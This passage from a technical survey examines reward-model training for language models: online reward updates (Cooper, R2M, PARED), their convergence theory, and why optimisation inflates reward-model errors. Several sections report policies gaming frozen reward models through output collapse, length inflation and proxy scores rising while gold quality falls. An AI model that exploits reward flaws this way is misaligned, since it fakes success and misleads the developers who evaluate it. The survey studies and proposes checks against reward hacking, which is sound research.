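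As $w$ shrinks, the correction approaches the true gradient, but dividing by a small $w$ magnifies the sampling noise, so the algorithm reduces $w$ slowly. It also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, to the lower level. This bonus gives the policy a unique optimum. The algorithm gradually reduces the bonus's weight so that the problem it solves approaches the one without the bonus.

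Each quantity falls as a power of the number of updates $k$. An exponent of 1/2, for example, means the quantity is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$.

| Quantity | Exponent with a fading bonus | Exponent with a fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Step size for the reward parameters | 9/10 | 2/3 |
| Step size for the policies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Step size for the value functions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight $w$ | 3/20 | 1/6 |
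| Entropy bonus | 1/20 | 0 |
| Bound on the squared upper-level gradient | 1/10 | 1/3 |

Zeng and colleagues want the value functions to change faster than the policies, but both step sizes decay with the same exponent, so they differ only in their starting values. The reward parameters' step size decays much faster. After a million updates, it has shrunk by a factor 250 times as large as the policies' step size has.

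The guaranteed rate of convergence with the fading bonus is extremely slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound falls to a quarter of its initial value after a million updates and to a tenth after ten billion. The bound applies to the best point visited so far, which the developer may not be able to identify, and it guarantees only that the gradient there is small, so the scores could still be far from the best available.

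Most results from 2024 and 2025 are for nested loops with a fixed entropy bonus. Shen and colleagues (2024) and Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) count only iterations, not samples, according to Zeng and colleagues. In the other analyses, halving the target for the squared gradient multiplies the number of samples needed by 16 (Thoma and colleagues, 2024), 11 (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) or 8 (Gaur and colleagues, 2025). For the single-loop method, the factor is also 8 with a fixed bonus, but 1,024 when the bonus fades. Its advantage over the nested methods is that the developer does not have to choose a target accuracy in advance.

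The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of language-model training. It covers a finite set of situations and actions, with a separate policy parameter for every combination and a nonzero chance of starting in any situation. It also assumes a form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition that weakens as the entropy bonus fades. Zeng and colleagues note that this condition holds if every action keeps at least some minimum probability. Without the bonus, though, the best policy usually gives worse actions a probability of zero.

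The theorem also requires the policy's Hessian to be invertible everywhere, but with the algorithm's softmax policy it never is. Adding the same number to all the parameters for one situation leaves the policy unchanged, so the objective is flat in that direction. Fixing one parameter per situation would remove the flat direction, but the curvature would still approach zero as the policy becomes certain of its choices, and the proof needs it to stay above a positive constant.

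Zeng and colleagues also trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets, with an automatic sentiment analyser in place of human judges. Both the policy and the reward model were four-layer networks. Their method reached a better sentiment score than either training with a frozen reward model or alternating updates that used only the ordinary gradient. They set the entropy bonus to zero throughout, so this run did not test the schedule in the theorem.

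### Cooper: updates anchored by a checker

Larger experiments have used simpler methods. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model for mathematics alongside the policy. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's response as input.

The method relies on a rule-based checker that compares final answers. When this checker accepted a response on a test set, it was right 96% of the time, but it recognised only 63% of the correct responses, because it often failed to parse unusual formats. Cooper therefore uses the reward model to score the policy's responses and the checker to supply training examples for the reward model. At each step it

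1. samples 16 responses to each problem and updates the policy on the reward model's scores;
2. picks a response that the checker accepts;
3. asks another language model to rewrite that response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and confirms with the checker that it does;
4. updates the reward model on this pair with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems for ten epochs. The table gives their average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five individual scores average 29.2.

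| Training reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Checker only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, training rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, just as accuracy on one of the benchmarks began to collapse. Under Cooper, rewards stayed near 0.5. Joint updating prevented the collapse, but it beat the checker alone by only about half a point, and Hong and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether such a small gain is reliable.

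During training, they also tracked the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of mathematics responses. It stayed around 89.7%, varying by less than half a point, which they took as evidence that the updates were stable. This does show that the reward model could still judge those responses. But the frozen reward model's accuracy on the same set was necessarily constant, at 89.4%, while the policy learned to exploit that model. Stable accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore cannot show that the scores are right for new ones.

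The checker determines which responses count as correct, so Cooper's reward model doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. But Cooper creates wrong answers by rewriting correct ones instead of using the policy's own mistakes, so a strange response that earns a high score might never appear as a negative example. Cooper also skips the reward update for a problem if the checker accepts none of the 16 responses, so a policy that had already collapsed would lead to few corrections of the reward model.

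### R2M: updates on the reward model's own rankings

No checker exists for most chat responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, which updates the reward model without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states for each response as well as the text. A small attention module combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation, and their influence grows over the run. Only this module and the score head are trained, which keeps the overhead low.

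For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to this pair and adds a term that widens the differences between scores within the group of responses. The table gives win rates in per cent when R2M is added to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The chat columns use length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

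| Reward model | Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| More training on labelled pairs before the run | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the score head updated online | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M had the highest win rate on all three tasks. But updating only the score head online made summaries worse by eight points, so frequent updates don't help in themselves. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise reduced the Llama chat result to 25.4.

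The original reward model was 72.3% accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Adding the untrained module lowered accuracy to 68.3% with the Qwen policy and 69.2% with Llama, but by the end of training it had risen to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. The improvement is encouraging because the updates used no outside labels. However, these results compare only the start and end of training on a fixed dataset, so they do not show how accurately R2M ranked the policy's latest responses.

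Training on its own rankings can also strengthen the reward model's errors. Suppose it wrongly scores one response 0.2 above another. If each response has its own score, the equation for a single label gives

$$e^d+d=e^{0.2}+0.2+2s,$$

where $d$ is the wrong lead and $s$ is the step size times the number of steps. When $s$ reaches 10, the lead has grown to 2.9. In a network, better-ranked pairs with similar hidden states could outweigh this effect, which may be how R2M's accuracy improved. If the policy finds a whole family of overrated responses, though, most nearby pairs will contain the same mistake.

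R2M's theoretical argument does not remove this risk. Its bound on the reward error is a constant plus a term that grows with the policy's distribution shift, and adding the hidden states shrinks only the constant.

### Frozen and online rewards in adversarial training

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) provides a direct comparison for opposed objectives. Its method, PARED, learned from 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. The reward model for each audience was a simple classifier trained to separate these expert responses from the policy's. It used eight features of a response (helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five topic proportions and length), along with their squares and products. The reward was the log of the classifier's probability that the response came from the expert.

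The policy was Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on the expert responses. The online run refitted the classifier before scoring each new batch. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to responses from the last 30 steps, along with matching expert responses. The frozen run kept the initial classifier. Both runs lasted 1,250 steps.

| Measurement | Frozen reward | Online reward |
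|---|---|---|
| Mean length in the first 50 steps, in tokens | 574 | 553 |
| Mean length in the last 50 steps, in tokens | 1,480 | 648 |
| Chance that an expert response outscores a policy response | 8% | 54% |
| Win rate against the model before fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The expert responses averaged 532 tokens. Because the classifier was simple, Wiliński and colleagues could see from its coefficients why the policy's responses grew longer. For adults, the length terms alone multiply the odds of being classed as expert by about ten when a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, before counting interactions with other features. The policy scored higher than the expert it was supposed to imitate, but its win rate fell below the 79.0% that fine-tuning alone had achieved.

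Refitting prevented most of this, but so did the simpler change of removing length from the features. When Wiliński and colleagues did that, the frozen reward reached a win rate of 83.7% and the online reward 84.6%. Length also did not grow much under a frozen reward when the policy started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, and judges then showed no clear preference between the frozen and online policies. Online updating therefore helped a lot where the policy could exploit a flaw in the frozen reward, and little elsewhere.

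The undamped $xy$ example spirals, but Wiliński and colleagues report no instability in their PARED runs. It probably helped that they refitted the classifier fully for each small policy step, penalised large coefficients, kept the original data in every refit and used a KL penalty. The classifier also had few features, which limited the ways it could oscillate. They report that a related method, VARL, became unstable when its classifier read whole stories and learned to use their length, but was steadier with summarised features.

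### Can an online reward model drift along with the policy?

The online PARED run did drift, with mean length rising by 17%, away from the expert average. A broader measure of the distance between the policy's and the expert's features tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. This distance also rose in the two other runs that started from fine-tuned policies, one with a different policy and one with different data. It fell in all three runs that started from the original models, where the policy had more left to learn from the expert.

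The classifier barely detected this drift. In the main run, its ability to tell the expert from the policy stayed close to chance, moving only from 52% to 54%. That can happen because it compares only averages, squares and products of the features, and two different distributions can match on those. The original data may also have contributed, since it kept half the weight in every refit and initially favoured longer responses. The drift may not have made the responses worse. Against the original model, the final policy had a win rate of 85.8% and the fine-tuned policy had 79.0%, although Wiliński and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two. Still, the drift means that a reward model near chance is weak evidence that the policy has matched the expert.

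The three larger experiments measured stability in different ways, and none repeatedly tested the online reward model on fresh responses with independent labels.

| Method | Length of run | Evidence of stability | Source of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 10 epochs of 10,000 problems | Accuracy on a fixed test set during training | Rule-based checker |
| R2M | 51,200 chat responses or 1 million summaries | Accuracy on a fixed test set, before and after | The reward model's own rankings |
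| PARED | 1,250 steps | Length, feature distance and classifier accuracy | Expert responses |

These runs support only the claim that joint updating can stay stable for about a thousand policy updates when the steps are small and something outside the reward model corrects it. R2M improved without outside correction, but longer runs would be most informative for that method.

A developer could detect drift by saving a copy of the reward model about every hundred steps and testing each copy on two sets of responses. The first is a fixed set from before training, which reveals forgetting. The second is a new sample from the current policy, labelled by people or by a checker not used in training. If accuracy holds on the fixed set but falls on the new one, the reward model is learning to reward the policy's errors, and the developer should pause the policy and collect outside labels before updating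 either model again.

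## How does optimising a policy enlarge the reward model's errors?

A reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. Across its training data, these errors may average to zero. But optimisation moves the policy towards responses with high scores, and a response is more likely to have a high score if its error is positive. The average error on the policy's responses therefore grows as the policy trains, even if no individual score changes.

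### Selecting error along with quality

Suppose each response's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, slightly more than Eisenstein and colleagues' largest models did on Reddit summaries.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so best-of-100 has an expected proxy reward of 3.55. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that on average, and the expected gold reward is 1.77.

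| Responses sampled | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Average error | Gold reward with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

If the reward model's error is Gaussian and independent of true quality, optimisation makes the proxy reward increasingly overestimate the gold reward. The gold reward also keeps rising, because on average half of even an extreme score is real quality. Independent Gaussian error therefore explains the widening gap, but not the fall in gold reward that defines overoptimisation.

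### When does the gold reward fall?

For best-of-$n$, the answer depends on the responses with the very highest scores. Let $u$ be a response's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the average gold reward at that percentile. The expected gold reward of best-of-$n$ is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,\mathrm{d}u.$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this known identity to prove that $V(n)$ can fall only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test, but it affects 1% of selections at $n=10$ and 63% at $n=1{,}000$.

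One cause of such a downturn is heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose half the responses are correct, with a gold reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a gold reward of 0. The table shows the share of correct responses among those with a given proxy reward, for three kinds of independent error. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially, while the Student-t distribution's tails are heavy.

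| Proxy reward | Gaussian, variance 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With Gaussian error, a response that scores 10 is almost certainly correct, because the error of 9 needed to reach 10 from 1 is far more likely than the error of 10 needed from 0. With heavy-tailed error, the two errors are nearly equally likely, so the score contains little information about quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the same patterns hold for any bounded gold reward. As $n$ grows, the selected response's gold reward approaches the best possible value under Gaussian error, a plateau under Laplace error, and the average for a random response under heavy-tailed error.

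Gaussian error can also make the gold reward fall if its size depends on quality. This is plausible for a trained reward model, because strange and bad responses may be unlike anything in the preference data, so their scores vary more. Let correct answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring correct one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates that this happens at about

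$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose the reward model's scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 for wrong answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers rises from 1.25 to 1.5, $n^\star$ falls from about 3,000 to about 7. The reward model's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer barely changes, from 73% to 71%.

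In simulations with up to 512 samples, Gui and colleagues found that the gold reward fell, as predicted, when errors were strongly heavy-tailed. It fell even with one simulated reward model that ranked 83% of pairs correctly. When Gaussian error was largest for the worst responses, best-of-$n$ could end up worse than random selection. With only slightly heavy tails, the gold reward was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall. A curve that rises up to the largest $n$ tested therefore does not show that a larger $n$ is safe.

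Accuracy rarely fell with real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested public sets of 32 responses per prompt from several domains with checkable answers, and found failures only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, one reward model failed when it received the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at $n=4$ and was 6 percentage points lower at $n=256$. The drop disappeared when the question was masked but the input kept its usual format, so the unfamiliar format probably mattered more than the missing information.

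### The KL penalty and the scale of the scores

Reinforcement learning selects on error too, with the KL penalty limiting how strongly. The earlier formula for the optimal policy follows from rewriting the objective. For a given prompt, let $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

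The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

This solution depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. If the starting policy's scores are Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the optimal policy raises the mean score by $s^2/\beta$ and has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the starting policy. In the running example, $s^2$ is 2 and half the rise in mean score is real improvement.

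| Penalty weight $\beta$ | KL divergence | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

If a developer keeps $\beta$ at 1 but the reward model's scores double, the policy's KL divergence quadruples, as in the second row. Margins tend to widen during training, so training the reward model for an extra epoch can increase the optimisation pressure even if the policy's settings stay the same. In this example the extra pressure raises the gold reward, because the error is Gaussian and independent. If the gold reward falls at high KL divergence, the same change could push the policy past the peak.

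Developers can prevent this by dividing all scores by their standard deviation on a sample of the starting policy's responses. Dividing by a single number corrects the overall scale, but it doesn't correct margins that have widened more for some kinds of response than for others. Best-of-$n$ needs no rescaling because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Heavy-tailed error can defeat the penalty

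The solution above exists only if $Z$ is finite. When a proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no penalty weight gives a finite optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point.

Suppose that, with probability $10/t$, a new policy produces a response with a proxy reward of about $t$. Such responses add about 10 to the average proxy reward. The new policy's KL divergence from the initial policy depends on how rare these responses were under that initial policy.

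| Score $t$ | New probability | KL divergence if the starting probability was $1/t^2$ | KL divergence if it was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

A tail whose probability shrinks as $1/t^2$ is heavy. In the last row, the policy gains 10 points of proxy reward but behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its gold reward hardly changes. With the exponentially shrinking tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 at every $t$.

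For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's gold reward without bound, provided that the error is independent of the gold reward and the gold reward has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors do not seem to be independent of quality, so the theorem does not guarantee good results in practice.

They then checked the tails of two reward models. One had 7 billion parameters, and its scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. They found no sign of exploits like those in the table, which need little KL divergence. But both reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and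 light tails in the total score suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it.

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, penalising a divergence other than KL may help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that with such a proxy and a KL penalty, the gold reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergence, which give more weight to the responses whose probability has risen most, kept the two rewards more closely aligned.

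### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues first measured these curves systematically, using the large gold model and smaller proxies described earlier. They plotted the gold reward against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it falls. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at $d=5$.

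The Gaussian example accounts for the rising part. Its gold reward equals $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ in every row of the KL table, so $a=1$ and $b=0$. A positive $b$ is evidence of errors that independent Gaussian noise cannot produce.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the amount of preference data. Developers therefore had no rule for deciding how far a policy should move when its reward model was trained on, say, 50,000 comparisons.

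### How much does more preference data help?

Aouad and colleagues propose such a rule. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they argue that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Their model contains a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of these responses suitable. The proof sets two ceilings on the gain:

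- **Divergence:** a policy with KL divergence $K$ can raise the mean of a Gaussian reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it knows every reward exactly.
- **Data:** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. About $2pM$ of those responses suit a given prompt, and the best of that many Gaussian rewards is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

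To show that a policy can come close to these ceilings, Aouad and colleagues choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair. This uses all $M$ comparisons and gives the full ranking of those responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response from a random subset small enough to stay within the KL limit. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives nearly the same order once $M$ is large.

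The logarithm makes extra data much less valuable. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling it again adds less than 3%. The KL limit should also grow slowly, by about 0.7 for each doubling of the data.

The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the proof, the proxy reward is the average gold reward given the labels, so a policy that maximises the proxy never loses gold reward by moving further, but this is not guaranteed when the proxy is a trained network.

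To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. The table shows the share of the variation in that peak ($R^2$) explained by each of four growth rules.

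| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. Growth was still close to logarithmic, and far slower than $\sqrt M$. For the smallest proxy, however, the data are consistent with both $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ comes mainly from the two larger proxies with clean labels. Aouad and colleagues did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels.

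The setting also limits what a developer can take from the rule. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so they did not measure the value of more comparisons on the same prompts. They found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer cannot do. They also trained no policies. Their second method reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, and gave almost the same fits. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8, so they did not test behaviour at larger divergences. They name human preferences and policy training as the next steps.

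### Scaling generative reward models

A reward model can also be a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied such judges in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, labelling the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

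The proxy judges came in two versions. Answer-only judges were trained by supervised learning to give a verdict directly. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Each judge was then used to train a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy was updated on that preference using the *Direct Preference Optimization* loss. The gold judge compared the resulting stories, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

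Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than answer-only judges did at every size, but answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, the average advantage of answer-only judges was 126 points. Training a thinking judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy. One with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training against the earlier version produced the better policy.

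Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Among thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. In a fit to all 16 runs, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size was associated with about 136 more rating points, but 16 runs are too few to establish a scaling law.

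Raychev and colleagues also compared trained judges with untrained ones, which were the original language models with a prompt. The table shows the gold ratings of policies trained with 4-billion-parameter thinking judges.

| Point in policy training | Trained judge | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating during the run | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| Step 460 | 501 | 542 |

The untrained judge's policy was ahead at step 460, but the trained judge's policy had been well ahead ten steps earlier. Because the ratings jump this much and each setting had one run, the late lead is weak evidence for leaving a judge untrained. There is clearer evidence that the trained judge's policy declined from its peak. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are not comparable, but it is typical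 of overoptimisation for the ratings to move in opposite directions. Among answer-only judges, the trained one kept its advantage throughout.

Stronger optimisation sometimes helped. With an answer-only judge, reducing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating reached from 357 to 1,122. These runs were short, so those with a strong penalty probably ended well before their gold ratings would have peaked.

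The results depend heavily on the gold judge, an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies, which might share their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from answer-only training in 42, which is close to chance. In one of the highly rated answer-only runs, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line.

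### Why can an accurate reward model teach slowly?

Earlier research had also found that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better question-answering models than highly accurate ones did. One possible reason is errors in the extreme scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues suggest another in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order, but the policy's gradient also depends on how far apart they are.

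Suppose that each response has its own adjustable parameter, and the policy turns these parameters into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the parameter for response $y$ is then

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The length of the whole gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's own responses. If the policy usually writes two responses with equal probability, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give each parameter a gradient of size 0.005, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.2. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but the policy initially learns 40 times faster from the second.

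For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. This limit is proportional to the reward's variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. It applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The main difficulty in the proof was ruling out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. They showed that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

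Two further theorems use the simplified policy with one parameter per response. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate one scores a single good response much higher than all the others. The best reward model for one starting policy can also be among the worst for another, because the two policies produce different responses and the same reward model may separate the scores of one set of responses but not the other. All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps.

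In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, after putting the scores on the same scale. They varied how many of each reward model's training pairs came from the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
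|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Optimising against the squeezed scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than optimising against less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained proxies worked better than optimising the gold reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.40 with average accuracy. The negative correlation is due in large part to the deliberately flattened reward model, and the comparison included only a handful of models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

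High variance in a reward model's scores makes the policy learn to raise those scores faster, even where they are wrong. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every starting policy, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. In longer runs of the main experiment, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on proxies than when it was trained on the gold scores, and sometimes fell. Variance therefore matters most in short runs, and accuracy matters more as training continues. For best-of-$n$, which has no gradient, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

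Rescaling only partly fixes flat scores. A reward model may have a normal spread of scores over a broad dataset because it scores gibberish very low, yet score all of the policy's fluent responses almost equally. Some algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), rescale the scores separately for each prompt. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and divides the differences between their scores by the scores' standard deviation. This makes the updates larger, but if the small differences are mostly error, it amplifies that error by the same factor.

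A bad response can also slow training without having the highest score. Suppose a policy writes an ordinary response 90% of the time, a bad one 9.99% of the time and an excellent one 0.01% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward model correctly ranks the excellent response highest, but the gradient for the bad one is initially about 470 times as large because the policy writes it much more often. As the bad response becomes more common, nearly all the policy's samples get the same score, so the gradient shrinks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a mediocre score for a bad output can stall a policy in this way.

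### Small errors between nearly equal responses

Nearly equal scores also make the final policy sensitive to small errors. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studied how the optimal policy changes when the reward changes slightly. If one response has the highest reward by a clear margin, a small enough change leaves the optimal policy the same. If several responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only optimal choice. To stay optimal, a policy that had divided its probability equally among $m$ tied responses would have to move $(m-1)/m$ of that probability to the response with the bonus, which is half for two responses and 90% for ten.

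Ties are common in language tasks because many different answers or lines of reasoning can earn the same reward. If the reward covers only the final answer, an honest derivation and a fabricated one tie when they reach the same answer, and a slight bias towards either can determine which the policy learns. Xu points out that developers can use this sensitivity deliberately, for example by adding a small penalty for unnecessary length.

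Xu's result applies to optimal policies without a penalty. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus makes the optimal policy change gradually with the reward, but reduces the reward it earns. The KL penalty has a similar effect, because the optimal policy can favour one of two responses that started equally likely by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the difference between their rewards.

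| Margin $\delta$ | Share of the favoured response, $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

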